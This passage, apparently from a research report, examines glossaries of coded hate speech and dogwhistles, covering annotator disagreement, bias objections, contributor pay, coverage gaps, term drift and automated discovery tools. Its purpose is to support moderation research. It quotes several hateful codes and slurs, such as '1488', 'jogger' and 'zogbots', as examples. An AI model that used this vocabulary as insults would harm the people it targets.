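| | Is the reference negative, positive, neutral or unclear? | India 0.83, Kenya 0.72, Nigeria 0.49 |

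The scores for gendered abuse were low even though the readers were careful and informed. Arora and colleagues recruited activists and researchers who had experienced online abuse or responded to it, and trained them in pairs on batches of a hundred posts. The pairs discussed every disagreement. The scores were low partly because the posts came without context, so each reader imagined a different situation. A technical error also sent a few posts to the same people more than once, and those people labelled five of the posts differently each time.

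In Nigeria, the readers often agreed that a comment referred to gender but disagreed about how. Koch and colleagues found 306 such comments there, compared with 42 in Kenya and 14 in India. One of their examples is "man must hustle", which could be a remark about life or a demand on men. They treat these disagreements as evidence that the comments are ambiguous, and that interpretation seems right for disagreements about many coded terms too.

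Tattle's group discussions let a contributor explain a regional meaning that nobody else in the session may have heard. But once people have discussed a term, their agreement no longer counts as several independent opinions. A compiler can get both shared knowledge and independent opinions by asking reviewers to judge each term alone, recording their answers, and only then letting them discuss it.

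### Objections to what gets listed

A writer in Quillette, an online magazine, objects that people now routinely attack politicians, pundits and performers by accusing them of dogwhistling, and that the accusers are mostly to the left of their targets. The writer traces the term to 1988, when Richard Morin, a pollster at *The Washington Post*, warned that people might hear something in a survey question that the researchers did not. In 2000 the Australian journalist Tony Wright turned the term into an accusation in an article about Prime Minister John Howard. Writers later applied it to earlier politics as well. In 2014 the legal scholar Ian Haney López described "law and order", a theme of Richard Nixon's 1968 campaign, as a coded appeal to racial fears.

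The Allen Institute's glossary can be criticized for including phrases that many politicians mean literally. Mendelsohn and colleagues treat "law and order" and "family values" as dogwhistles, and their study of racist dogwhistles in Congress also includes "hardworking Americans". The choice of sources may add a political slant. The compilers cite, among other articles, a list of antisemitic dogwhistles used by Donald Trump. If journalists accuse one party of using dogwhistles more often than another, a glossary built from their articles will contain more of that party's phrases, regardless of which party uses more coded language.

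Most of the accusations go in one direction, but that doesn't show that any particular one is false. Some go the other way, and one headline in the essay concerns a backlash against a Labour Party tweet about the Conservative politician Rishi Sunak. Compilers should judge an entry by whether there is good evidence that some speakers have used the phrase as code.

Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that coded terms can have harmless literal meanings. This warning is a reasonable safeguard for researchers who read it, but it does much less to protect someone whose post is removed because a developer loaded the terms without it.

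Saxena, of Hatebase, partly conceded the objection in the 2022 interview, saying that groups sometimes label speech as hateful when they merely dislike it and that "these systems can also be used to silence people". Saxena said Hatebase monitored speech for research and did not police it. Hatebase's farewell statement says its work included defending free expression and dissent, even by people who disparage others. But the statement also lists content moderators among the people Hatebase helped, so the data was not used only for research. Hatebase answered the objection that hate depends more on context than on vocabulary by calling vocabulary the "low-hanging fruit" and saying it hoped to broaden its approach later.

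Some disputes are about which groups can be targets of hate speech. Liartis and colleagues include political affiliation among the characteristics a term can target, and 774 of their 3,904 English entries, about a fifth, carry that label. They adopt the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and any "other identity factor". It is debatable whether a party or an ideology is an identity in this sense. A platform whose rules don't protect political groups should remove the entries that target only political affiliation before it uses the vocabulary.

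The purpose of a list also affects how readily its compilers should add a term. The activists who advised Tattle wanted a tool to hide abuse from their own screens, and said they could accept a model that hid too much. That is reasonable when each user decides whether to install the tool. A platform that used the same list to delete posts for everyone would apply a standard the advisers never proposed for deletion.

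UCLA's glossary handles disagreement by listing several definitions of each word, sorted by source, so that readers can compare what scholars, journalists, legislators and advocates say. The same layout would work for a disputed phrase such as "sex-based rights", with an opponent's explanation next to one from someone who uses it sincerely. A moderator would still have to decide what to do with a post, but would know that the phrase's meaning was disputed.

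### Pay, strain and contributors' rights

Hatebase relied on unpaid volunteers. In 2018 it asked native speakers of 25 priority languages to give as little as an hour. According to the Sentinel Project, more than 1,000 academics, organisations, government agencies and businesses were using the data by then.

Tattle paid its contributors, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that setting a fair rate was difficult. For the slur list, Tattle paid the four media organisations, not the individuals. In a related project in 2024, 23 contributors wrote Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models. Tattle paid each of them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India, and later shared out the leftover money. Most of those interviewed were satisfied with the pay. One, an assistant professor, compared it to a gift or a prize, but acknowledged that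 people without a secure income might see it differently. A past contributor had declined to join because the pay was too low.

Koch and colleagues paid the people who labelled their Indian comments 400 rupees a day, a third of what Tattle paid for one hour. Liartis and colleagues paid the experts who reviewed their vocabularies but had too little funding to pay the 18 people who labelled the test texts. Paying more can make it harder for an organisation to win work. Tattle learned that its bid for the prompt project had looked expensive and concluded that funders were unlikely to support the same approach on a larger scale.

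For an earlier set of about 8,000 tweets, Tattle paid contributors by the post so that they could work at their own speed. For the prompt-writing workshops, it paid them for their time because it wanted them to talk freely instead of hurrying to reach a target. The contributors interviewed had no strong preference between the two. For a glossary of coded terms, paying for time seems safer, since paying by the entry would reward people for adding doubtful entries.

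Compilers can credit annotators more easily than they can pay them, but not every annotator wants credit. Arora and colleagues began with twenty annotators and finished with sixteen. They listed all their annotators as co-authors except one, who had asked for anonymity. Compilers should offer that choice, because people who publicly explain hate groups' codes may become targets.

The work can also be distressing. Tattle's contributors could open the documents only during the workshops, which took place at most once a week and lasted no more than 90 minutes. They worked in groups, so nobody faced the material alone. In the prompt-writing project, Tattle also arranged access to trauma-informed counselling. Koch and colleagues gave their annotators a content warning, let them take breaks and invited them to contact the team about distressing comments. Hatebase's volunteers could contribute on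 their own, so such limits would have been hard to apply.

Tattle has not settled who should control the slur list. It has explored offering the list to social media companies, which rarely have staff who can recognise abuse in Indian languages. This raises the question of whether companies that neglected the problem for years should get the list free. If they pay, Tattle could share the income with contributors as royalties. Contributors might also want to withdraw their entries or forbid certain uses, but a withdrawal would be hard to enforce once a company had copied the list.

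Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that most contributors preferred to leave these decisions to Tattle. Some, including journalists who had faced physical violence, had more urgent worries, and one of these journalists asked why anyone was trying to solve online abuse at all. Most who gave an opinion favoured letting platforms use the data, even without payment, if it would help women and queer and trans people a little. One contributor disagreed, questioned the licensing terms of the prompt dataset and asked for more independent control.

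## Measuring which communities, languages and settings are covered

A glossary's recall is the share of all coded terms in use that it lists. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody has a complete list to compare the glossary with. Mendelsohn and colleagues faced this problem when they tested how many dogwhistles GPT-3, an early large language model, could name, so they scored its answers against their own glossary. Some answers may have been dogwhistles that the glossary lacked, such as "Second Amendment rights", a phrase about gun ownership.

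Compilers can learn something about what they have missed by counting their entries by target group and register, comparing their glossary with someone else's, or reading real posts to look for coded terms they haven't listed. Counting is the easiest, but a low count for a group may mean either that the compilers overlooked terms aimed at it or that there are few to find.

### What the Allen Institute's glossary contains

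An appendix by Mendelsohn and colleagues breaks down the glossary's 340 mostly American entries by persona:

| Persona | Entries |
|---|---|
| Racist (mostly anti-Black) | 76 |
| Transphobic | 73 |
| Antisemitic | 73 |
| White supremacist | 48 |
| Islamophobic | 16 |
| Anti-Latino | 6 |
| Homophobic | 6 |
| Anti-Asian | 3 |
| Anti-LGBTQ | 3 |
| Xenophobic | 2 |
| Misogynistic | 1 |
| Others: conservative (8), anti-liberal (7), anti-vaccine (5), religious (4), climate change denier (4), liberal (3), anti-GMO (2) | 33 |

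The three largest personae account for 222 entries, or 65%. Only one entry is misogynistic, though English surely has more coded expressions of contempt for women. Some of the transphobic entries probably come from RationalWiki's "TERF glossary", and the compilers name no comparable source for misogyny.

Each entry has a single persona, so the table can't show when a term targets several groups. The 48 white supremacist entries are especially hard to assign to a target. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, wrongly describes the glossary as 300 antisemitic dogwhistles, about four times the real number. Such mistakes would be less likely if compilers published a table like this one next to the download link.

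The glossary has 193 entries in the formal/offline register and 147 in the informal/online one. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) charts the personae by register and reports only five formal white supremacist entries, which would leave 43 informal ones. The figure of five may be slightly off, since Mendelsohn and colleagues report that GPT-3 named 83.3% of the formal white supremacist terms, which is possible with six entries but not with five. Either way, the glossary has almost no white supremacist terms suited to searching political speeches. This may not be an oversight, because politicians have good reason to avoid codes such as 1488.

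### How gaps pass into datasets

To build Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 examples, Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit and the US Congressional Record for the glossary's terms, then had a language model pick out coded uses. Racist terms are the most common in the glossary and in both the Reddit and Congress portions of the dataset. The researchers warn that this distribution reflects the glossary's biases and may not match how people use dogwhistles.

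The effect could be large for misogyny. The 45 Reddit communities searched include r/incels, r/Braincels and r/TheRedPill, all known for hostility to women. But a search using a glossary with only one misogynistic entry would find little coded misogyny even there. Readers who didn't know this might conclude from the totals that these communities were mainly hostile to other groups.

The researchers' choices also affected the totals. They left "Federal Reserve" out of the Congress search because harmless uses were so common and an initial check had found no coded ones. This was a sensible way to reduce computation, but it means the dataset can't show whether any member of Congress used the phrase antisemitically.

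If two groups are each the target of 1,000 coded posts, but listed terms appear in 800 of the posts about one group and 200 of the posts about the other, a keyword search will make the first group look four times as heavily attacked. Dividing each total by the number of glossary entries for that group wouldn't correct this, since one popular term can appear in more posts than fifty rare ones. Comparing counts for the same group over time is safer, as long as the glossary covers old and new terms about equally well.

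It can be hard to tell where a gap in coverage came from. For *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for posts that express racial stereotypes and replies that challenge them with a story. They found candidate posts using neutral identity words, slurs from a website and dogwhistles from the Allen Institute's glossary. They then used a language model to classify which posts expressed a stereotype and about whom.

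| Target | Identity words | Dogwhistles | Slurs | Stereotype posts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9 | 28 | 616 | 868 |
| Asian | 19 | 25 | 345 | 1,198 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 24 | 175 | 71 |
| Other | – | – | – | 1,463 |

Hispanic people have the shortest list of slurs and by far the fewest posts. But the lists can't fully explain the gap, because the numbers of dogwhistles are nearly equal across groups, and the search found more posts about Asian people than about Black people even though the list of anti-Asian slurs is much shorter. A later step, which kept only communities where at least half the posts contained a listed term, may have contributed, since people may discuss Hispanic immigrants mostly in forums about other things. The printed instructions to the language model also offer "Mexican" as a target instead of "Hispanic", so the model may have put posts about Cubans or Puerto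 Ricans under "Other". Gunturi and colleagues compared only Black and Asian targets, which seems right with only 71 Hispanic posts.

The "Other" row is the largest, although the researchers had no word list for these targets. They found these posts only because the posts also contained a term for one of the three listed groups. A search designed for the unlisted groups would presumably have found many more.

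This list has 25 anti-Asian dogwhistles but the glossary has only three anti-Asian entries, so most of the 25 must be surface forms, additions, or entries that the glossary lists under another persona. For example, "Abolish birthright citizenship" is anti-Latino in the glossary and anti-Asian in this list. Counting entries by persona can therefore understate how many terms are relevant to a group.

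### Estimating missing terms from two lists

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, trace the formula to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Applied to glossaries, it is:

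estimated total = terms on list A × terms on list B / terms on both lists

As an illustration with invented figures for the second list, suppose list A has 340 terms, list B has 200, and 80 terms are on both. List A then contains 80 of list B's 200 terms, or 40%. If list B is a fair sample of all coded terms, list A should contain about 40% of those too, and the total is:

340 × 200 / 80 = 850

The two lists have 460 different terms between them, so about 390 would be on neither. Chapman's standard correction for small samples adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which lowers the estimated total to 845.

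The method assumes that the compilers worked independently, but glossary compilers often copy from one another. Suppose list B's compilers copied 100 terms from list A and found the other 100 themselves. List A would contain all the copied terms and, as before, 40% of the others. The overlap would be 140 and the estimate 340 × 200 / 140, or about 486, although the true total is still 850. If list B were entirely copied, the estimate would be 340, and list A would appear complete. A compiler who recorded the source of every entry could remove the copied terms and get the correct estimate of 340 × 100 / 40 = 850 from the rest.

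Compilers who never see each other's work may still read the same newspapers, so that both list "cosmopolitan" and miss a code that only a few hundred people on one forum understand. This also makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Paris and colleagues describe a similar case from the early web. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines, and noted that their figure was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data in 2004, accounting for the fact that some pages were easier to find than others, and got roughly 2.5 times the original figure.

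Other mistakes make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked mathematical proof, points out that wrong entries have this effect. If list A contained exactly the 850 real coded terms and only 160 of list B's 200 terms were really coded, the formula would give 850 × 200 / 160, or about 1,063, instead of 850. The estimate is also too high when two lists spell the same term differently and the compiler fails to match them.

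Lists on different subjects cause the largest errors. The word list for *MABPD* (2026), a system for detecting biased language, overlaps with a dogwhistle glossary by less than 2%, according to its developers. For a glossary of 340 terms, an overlap of 2% would imply a total of 17,000 terms. More plausibly, the two lists mostly contain different things, since the developers count only about 45 of their entries as slurs, epithets or coded expressions aimed at groups.

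Comparing two glossaries makes most sense within one language and target group. The Allen Institute's antisemitic entries and AJC's glossary would suit this, but Mendelsohn and colleagues link to an AJC entry in their paper, so anyone comparing the two would first have to check for copied entries. Because the result could be too high or too low, it is more useful as a rough warning than as a number to publish on its own.

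### Looking for unlisted terms in real posts

Reading posts sampled without using the glossary measures coverage more directly. If trained readers find 40 coded uses in the sample, and 28 of them contain a listed term, the glossary's recall on that sample is 28/40, or 0.70. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The readers will also overlook codes they don't know, so the true figure is probably lower.

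This figure measures the share of coded uses that a glossary covers, not the share of coded terms. A glossary could lack most of the terms in circulation and still cover most uses if it had the popular ones. The share of uses is more useful for a moderation system, provided someone also checks it for each target group, because overall recall could be 0.70 while recall for uses aimed at a small minority was only 0.10.

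Coded hate is rare in ordinary posts, which is the main difficulty in measuring coverage. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studied harmless coded language in Chinese online reviews, where customers disguise complaints. Its dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them annotated for coded language, but the researchers say its coverage of rare and novel forms is still limited. A random sample of posts would need to be far larger to contain many hateful codes.

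Compilers therefore tend to look where they expect to find codes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected comments on contentious subjects, such as gender and food safety, from the Chinese platform Weibo and had a language model pick out possible new terms. *IYKYK* describes earlier work by de Kock, who extracted extremist in-group vocabulary from online conversations based on who used a word and when, with experts checking the results. *Coded term discovery for online hate speech detection*, from American University, proposes a tool that suggests emerging antisemitic terms to human monitors and shows them the posts. Such searches are good for finding new entries, but they can't measure recall for a whole platform because the posts aren't representative of it.

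The way compilers confirm terms can also leave gaps in coverage. Cui and colleagues kept a term only if its harmful meaning was apparent from the first page of web search results, to avoid calling a word toxic before people generally understood it that way. This is a good safeguard against false accusations, but it excludes codes that only insiders know.

Sampling can also reveal missing meanings of terms already in the glossary. When Kruk and colleagues checked 400 of their examples by hand, about 16 seemed to use a listed term in a coded sense that the glossary didn't give. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as code for Muslims, but one Reddit user applied it to liberals who support LGBTQ rights. Counting terms wouldn't reveal this gap, and a reviewer who relied on the entry would misidentify the target.

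### Languages other than English

English has by far the most hate speech datasets, according to the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), with Italian and German well behind. The survey found no sign that English was becoming less dominant, and English also consistently appeared in datasets of mixed-language writing. Hate speech datasets consist of labelled posts, which can help a compiler find terms but don't explain those terms as a glossary does.

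Chinese now has substantial lists. Cui and colleagues list 974 terms with their conventional and current meanings, though their categories include sex, crime and political allusions as well as insults. One entry is "Android", which some people use for those they consider poor or tasteless, as opposed to owners of Apple phones. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that another Chinese dataset, STATE ToxiCN, comes with 830 hate slang entries from online forums. The two collections are unsuitable for a two-list estimate because Cui and colleagues took some of their candidates from STATE ToxiCN.

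Chandhiramowuli and colleagues say that almost no resources document abusive slurs and phrases in Indian languages. Even Tattle's list leaves out languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Bengali and Telugu. The *GENDIS* word lists for Kenya and Nigeria cover references to gender, so they would help little with ethnic or religious codes there. Hatebase covered far more languages before its makers retired it.

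Coverage of European languages is uneven. Liartis and colleagues have about fourteen times as many entries in English as in Greek, a difference that must come largely from Wiktionary rather than from greater hatred among English speakers. Researchers have studied individual codes in other languages, such as "culture enricher", the Swedish far right's ironic name for an immigrant, but studies of single terms don't provide the coverage of a glossary.

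Glossary compilers could draw on labelled posts in Arabic, Urdu and Persian. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes a 2025 dataset of 5,240 Arabic and Urdu tweets. *ParsHate* (2026) covers Persian posts from 2013 to 2022 and marks implicit hate, its target and the words that express it. Those words could be a good starting point for a Persian glossary because they span a decade and are already linked to targets.

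Translating an English glossary would often give the wrong result, though it would be quicker. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) found that the most frequent targets of hateful comments in Singapore differed between English, Chinese and Malay. A translated glossary would also miss local words, which have no English original. The labelling guidelines for *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation model for Singapore, explain local slang, including derogatory names for Chinese people, and state that the list isn't exhaustive.

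### Groups with few or no entries

None of the personae in the Allen Institute's glossary refers to caste, disability or Roma. Terms for these groups might be listed under a broader label such as "racist", but users couldn't filter for them by persona. Tattle's categories include caste and ableism. Liartis and colleagues use categories for disability, age and addiction but not caste, so a caste slur would have to go under ethnicity, religion, occupation or socioeconomic status.

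If a glossary groups Roma under ethnicity, that category could have hundreds of entries without one about Roma, and the totals would not show the gap. A compiler can avoid this by recording the specific group in each entry and using broad categories only for summaries.

Migrants pose a different difficulty because the word brings to mind different people in different countries. The Allen Institute's glossary has six anti-Latino and two xenophobic entries, which suit debates about the southern US border. Gunturi and colleagues likewise put "illegal aliens" and "secure the border" in their Hispanic list. Neither list would help a moderator in Turkey, where *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) includes refugees and Alevis, a religious minority, among the most frequent targets of hate speech. In Singapore, hostile comments about migrants and foreign nationals often concern jobs, safety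 or the fear of replacement, according to *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*. A compiler could search for new terms in arguments about those subjects.

Having too few entries for a group also makes it impossible to test a detector fairly on that group. With one misogynistic term, a detector's score for misogyny can only be 0% or 100%. GPT-3 named all the formal Islamophobic terms in the glossary, but there were at most 16. Before reporting results by group, a developer should check that each group has enough terms for a meaningful percentage.

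### Emojis, images and profile names

Most glossaries collect words, so they tend to have fewer codes in other forms. The Allen Institute's glossary has 35 symbol entries, about a tenth of the total, including numbers and abbreviations as well as emojis. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that transphobic dogwhistles are often emojis and often appear in screen names and profile bios instead of posts. Silent Signals contains only Reddit posts, comments and speeches, so it would miss dogwhistles in screen names and bios even if the glossary listed every emoji.

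A keyword filter can match an emoji because computers store it as a character. Detecting the same symbol in a photograph or meme requires software that compares or interprets images. Cui and colleagues left memes for future work, although they say that people increasingly express implicit toxicity this way. Glossary compilers can record whether each code usually appears in the text of a post, a display name, a bio or a picture. Developers would then know which parts of an account their filter has to examine and which entries it can't detect.

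Some collections already cover visual codes. Hatepedia, an online database from the Holocaust Education Centre's research project on online hate, includes symbols and meme characters as well as terms and themes. The ADL has a database of hate symbols, most of which belong to white supremacist groups, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). Adding the ADL's symbols to the Allen Institute's glossary would improve its coverage of images but do little for the groups that now have only one or two entries.

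## Keeping a glossary current and in existence

Even a glossary that covered every group and every kind of symbol would soon have gaps, because people coin new codes and change how they use old ones. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, criticise the standard lists of abusive words, including Hatebase's, for not recording how the senses of a word change over time. They also cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues, in which the F1 scores of hate speech classifiers fell by more than 10 to 15% on posts from a period far from that of their training data.

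A glossary can also disappear altogether, as Hatebase's and the ADL's users found.

### How an entry goes out of date

In 2020, after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running, racists began to use "jogger" as code for Black people. A moderator relying on a glossary finished in 2019 would have read the word literally. Other new terms grow out of old ones. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, found "zogbots" on Reddit, a word for people who supposedly obey a "Zionist Occupied Government". The glossary they used listed the conspiracy theory but not this word.

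A term in a glossary can acquire another target. In Swedish, "globalist" can refer to Jews, to opponents of nationalism or to an elite, according to *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025). If a glossary gave only the antisemitic meaning, reviewers might misread an attack on supporters of the European Union as antisemitic and remove it under a rule that protects Jews.

A dogwhistle stops being useful once outsiders recognise it, as Mendelsohn and colleagues concluded about "Willie Horton". Many of the more liberal members of Congress who mentioned Horton after 1988 were presumably criticising the advertisement that had made him famous. A researcher who used an undated glossary entry to search speeches from the 1990s would count those critics as using racist code. The entry should therefore give the period of coded use as well as the meaning.

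An entry can be worth keeping even after its term becomes widely known. Many outsiders now know what 1488 means, and it is still a white supremacist slogan. Publicity has made that meaning harder to deny, so a moderator has less to prove.

### Swedish dogwhistles on two forums

Terms also spread to people who don't know where they came from. Boholm and colleagues studied this by following three terms in posts from 2010 to 2024 on two Swedish forums. Flashback covers almost any subject and has a strong anti-immigrant current, while Familjeliv ("family life") is mainly about parenting and everyday matters. The terms were *globalist*; *återvandring* ("re-migration"), which sounds voluntary but can mean deportation; and *berika* ("enrich"), which can be used ironically to accuse immigrants of crime and destruction.

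To measure how strongly a forum used a term in its coded sense, they needed the coded sense in plain words. An earlier survey had asked Swedes to replace possible dogwhistles in sentences with words of their own, and 900 people had completed it. A language model converted the replacements that expressed the coded meaning into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It did the same for the forum sentences containing the term. The researchers then compared the average vector for each quarter's sentences with the average for the replacements:

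intensity = 1 − arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The result lies between 0 and 1. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.5 gives an intensity of 0.67. A high intensity for *återvandring* means that people used it in much the same contexts as "deportation".

They then tested whether changes in intensity on one forum helped predict later changes on the other, beyond what the second forum's own history could. For *berika* and *återvandring*, changes on Flashback predicted changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later. The clearest effects came after nine months for *berika*, and after six and nine months for *återvandring*. Changes on Familjeliv did not predict later changes on Flashback for any of the three terms.

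For *globalist*, the test showed no significant effect in either direction. Boholm and colleagues suggest that Familjeliv's members may already have been avoiding the word because of its link with antisemitic conspiracy theories. That would be another case of outsiders learning a code, but there are too few data to confirm it. *Globalist* appeared only 122 times on Familjeliv, compared with 31,672 times on Flashback, and the researchers had to estimate values for the quarters when nobody used it. The result for *berika* is the firmest, because the word appeared 1,134 times on Familjeliv and there were hardly any quarters when nobody used it.

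Prediction doesn't prove influence, since both forums may have reacted to the same news and Flashback may have reacted faster. Still, Flashback's earlier use of the terms fits a previous case study of "culture enricher", in which Mathilda Åkerlund found that Flashback had carried far-right language towards mainstream media and politicians.

A compiler could use such a lead by watching the forums where codes become common first. Three to nine months is enough time to write or revise an entry if the compiler checks them at least every quarter. But Boholm and colleagues tracked terms they already knew were dogwhistles, so their method can't detect new ones. The compiler should also use the entry to warn reviewers when a term has spread, because a parent who writes *återvandring* on Familjeliv may have picked it up from a politician and never have visited Flashback.

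### Finding new terms automatically

Reading forums every quarter takes a lot of work, and researchers have tried to automate the search. Sasse and colleagues created FETCH!, a standard test for programs that do this. A program receives a collection of posts and about a fifth of the dogwhistles known to occur in them, called seeds. It then has to find the rest. The test uses three collections:

- About 16,000 Reddit posts from the Silent Signals dataset, each containing a dogwhistle that GPT-4 had identified.
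- About 300,000 posts from Gab, where hate speech is more common than on most networks.
- Seven million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which one million contain a term from the Allen Institute for AI's glossary.

A program gets credit for a dogwhistle if it returns any of the surface forms, and recall counts only terms that occur in the collection. To spare human reviewers from long lists of wrong suggestions, the test uses a version of the F-score that gives more weight to precision than F1 does:

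F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Sasse and colleagues first tried three existing methods. One learns a vector for each word from the words around it and returns the seeds' nearest neighbours. The other two hide a seed in a sentence and use a language model to predict which words or phrases fit the gap. They report that all three scored below 5% on every collection, although their detailed results list 5.91% for the word vectors on Reddit.

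The researchers' own method, EarShot, works as follows.

1. A language model turns every post into a vector, and the program stores the vectors in a searchable database.
2. For each post that contains a seed, the program finds the post with the most similar vector. That post may express a related idea in different words.
3. In the direct version, a large language model then lists any dogwhistles in the posts that the program has found.
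4. In the filtered version, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards the posts that seem harmless. Software for extracting keywords then picks out the most important words in the others.

The table gives the best F0.5 score for each approach, in per cent.

| Collection | Best earlier method | EarShot, direct | EarShot, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.91 | 23.29 | 14.55 |
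| Gab | 1.86 | 3.52 | 5.70 |
| Twitter | 2.47 | 1.17 | 4.63 |

EarShot beat the earlier methods on all three collections, but its best result came from the easiest one, where every post contains a dogwhistle. The direct version had a precision of 20% and a recall of 56% on that collection. On Twitter, the filtered version had a precision of 10% and found 1.5% of the hidden terms. The direct version found 60% of them, but its precision was 0.94%, so a reviewer would have to reject about 105 suggestions for every listed dogwhistle. An ordinary sample of tweets would probably be harder still, since one in seven tweets in this collection contained a listed term.

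FETCH! tests the search for new terms by hiding old ones. If a program finds a real code that the glossary lacks, the test counts it as a mistake. The researchers therefore also read the output of their best systems. They found no new terms on Twitter, but on Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in the film *Black Panther*, used to insult Black people. The glossary may also have been in the language models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

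EarShot was weakest on the terms compilers most need help with. It missed emojis, recent coinages such as "jogger", and phrases with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve" and "Willie Horton". It mostly returned older, better-known terms, though it found a few newer ones on Reddit. Sasse and colleagues used small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so that other researchers could rerun the experiments more easily. Today's leading models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what the same method could achieve now.

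### Searching for antisemitic terms

American University's *Coded term discovery for online hate speech detection* (2024) describes a narrower search, limited to antisemitism. The team used 16 known terms as seeds to collect 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms, including Telegram and GETTR. A program then extracted two- and three-word phrases that were frequent and characteristic of particular posts. Because the team wanted only coded terms, the program removed the seeds and any phrase with an obviously Jewish reference, which left 94 phrases.

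To decide which of these phrases were antisemitic, the program compared their contexts with those of 14 of the seeds. It used BERT, an older language model that the team had trained further on 56,000 similar posts. The program repeated the comparison with ten different amounts of surrounding text and accepted a phrase if its similarity to the seeds was above the median in at least nine of the ten comparisons.

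The team judged 29 of the 94 phrases to be antisemitic. The best version of the program had a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.72, so it accepted about 24 of the 29 along with about 14 others. It scored far higher than EarShot, but on an easier task. Recall was calculated only over the 29 antisemitic phrases among the candidates, so it does not account for any codes that the program failed to extract from the posts. The program also ignored single words, because the team had no good way of filtering them, so it could not have discovered "globalist".

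A phrase counted as antisemitic, and so as a correct answer, if it appeared in any of three existing glossaries, even inside the definition of another term. This generous rule may be why the correct answers include "interest groups". The team judged phrases in none of the glossaries by searching the web and applying written rules.

### Results from 2026

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave language models a classification of the ways people disguise meaning, instead of a list of terms. They tested it on 2,000 human-annotated posts from TikTok and Bluesky. With all three models, it worked better than four existing classifications or no classification, both for recognising posts with coded language and for locating the coded words. Ways of disguising meaning probably change more slowly than vocabulary, so the classification should need updating less often.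 But it covers indirect language of all kinds, including harmless ones, so a compiler would still have to work out which terms were hateful.

To build the HALTT lexicon, Franzese and colleagues combined nine lists, including Hatebase and Wiktionary's derogatory terms, and looked for old words that had shifted in meaning and had both a harmless and a derogatory sense.

| Stage | Terms left |
|---|---|
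| Nine lists combined | 21,263 |
| After removing plurals, very short words and words without a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| After requiring a harmless and a derogatory sense, and checking frequency in old newspapers and modern posts | 2,503 |
| After a language model had judged the definitions | 522 |
| After a second step with a language model and manual checks | 19 |

The researchers hid each word from the language model that judged its definitions, because models tend to assume that a word which is offensive today has always been offensive. They also tracked five words that they knew should survive, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", to check that the filters weren't discarding good candidates. Other compilers could easily copy that precaution.

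The 19 terms have 117 recorded senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. Reviewers could use this information, which is much more detailed than an ordinary word list, to tell the senses apart. However, every term had to appear at least four times in American newspapers published before 1965 and have a sense that Wiktionary's volunteers had already labelled as offensive. Researchers can therefore use the method to document how an old word changed, but not to find a code that nobody has described.

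### What a person still has to check

A program that compares contexts finds terms that occur near hateful language, many of them innocent. The American University program accepted "New York City", "plain sight" and "big part". Those mistakes are easy to spot, but "FEMA camps" is harder to judge. The term refers to a conspiracy theory that the US emergency management agency plans to imprison citizens. The team classed it as a new antisemitic term because believers connect the camps with a "New World Order". Someone can believe in the camps without blaming Jews, so a compiler would need evidence from several writers, ideally including one who states the connection explicitly.

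People can also read too much into a word once they know that codes exist. Sasse and colleagues discuss a Gab post claiming that past reasons for expelling Jews "echo today's reasons". They interpret "echo" as an allusion to the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. But the post is hostile to Jews even if "echo" isn't coded, and its writer may have used the word in its ordinary sense. A useful check is to replace the suspected term with an ordinary synonym. If the post is still as hateful, it is poor evidence that the term is coded.

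The reviewer should also ask who is using the term and why. Sasse and colleagues warn that a discovery program could expose language that protects activists or marginalised groups, and could wrongly flag minority communities' speech more often than other people's. Their system reflects American culture, so it may misjudge phrases from elsewhere. They recommend that people review its output before anyone acts on it.

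This review takes time. If a program suggested 200 terms a month with a precision of 10%, and each took ten minutes to check, reviewers would spend about 33 hours finding 20 terms, before writing any entries. A small project may do better to search one language and one target group at a time.

### How Hatebase closed

The Sentinel Project retired Hatebase in 2022, saying in its closing notice that it wanted to concentrate on "other important initiatives". It deleted the user data and withdrew the programming interface that had let other software fetch the vocabulary automatically. It left the website online as a browsable archive, but only "for the time being".

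The words therefore outlasted the service, at least for a while. A developer whose filter fetched terms from the interface would have needed a stored copy or another supplier. Hatebase's *What other hate speech data sources are available?* directs visitors to more current resources. Researchers have nevertheless kept using the old data, so an abandoned glossary can influence new tools long after anyone has stopped correcting it. Franzese and colleagues, for example, included Hatebase among their nine lists four years after it had closed.

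### Why the ADL removed its glossary

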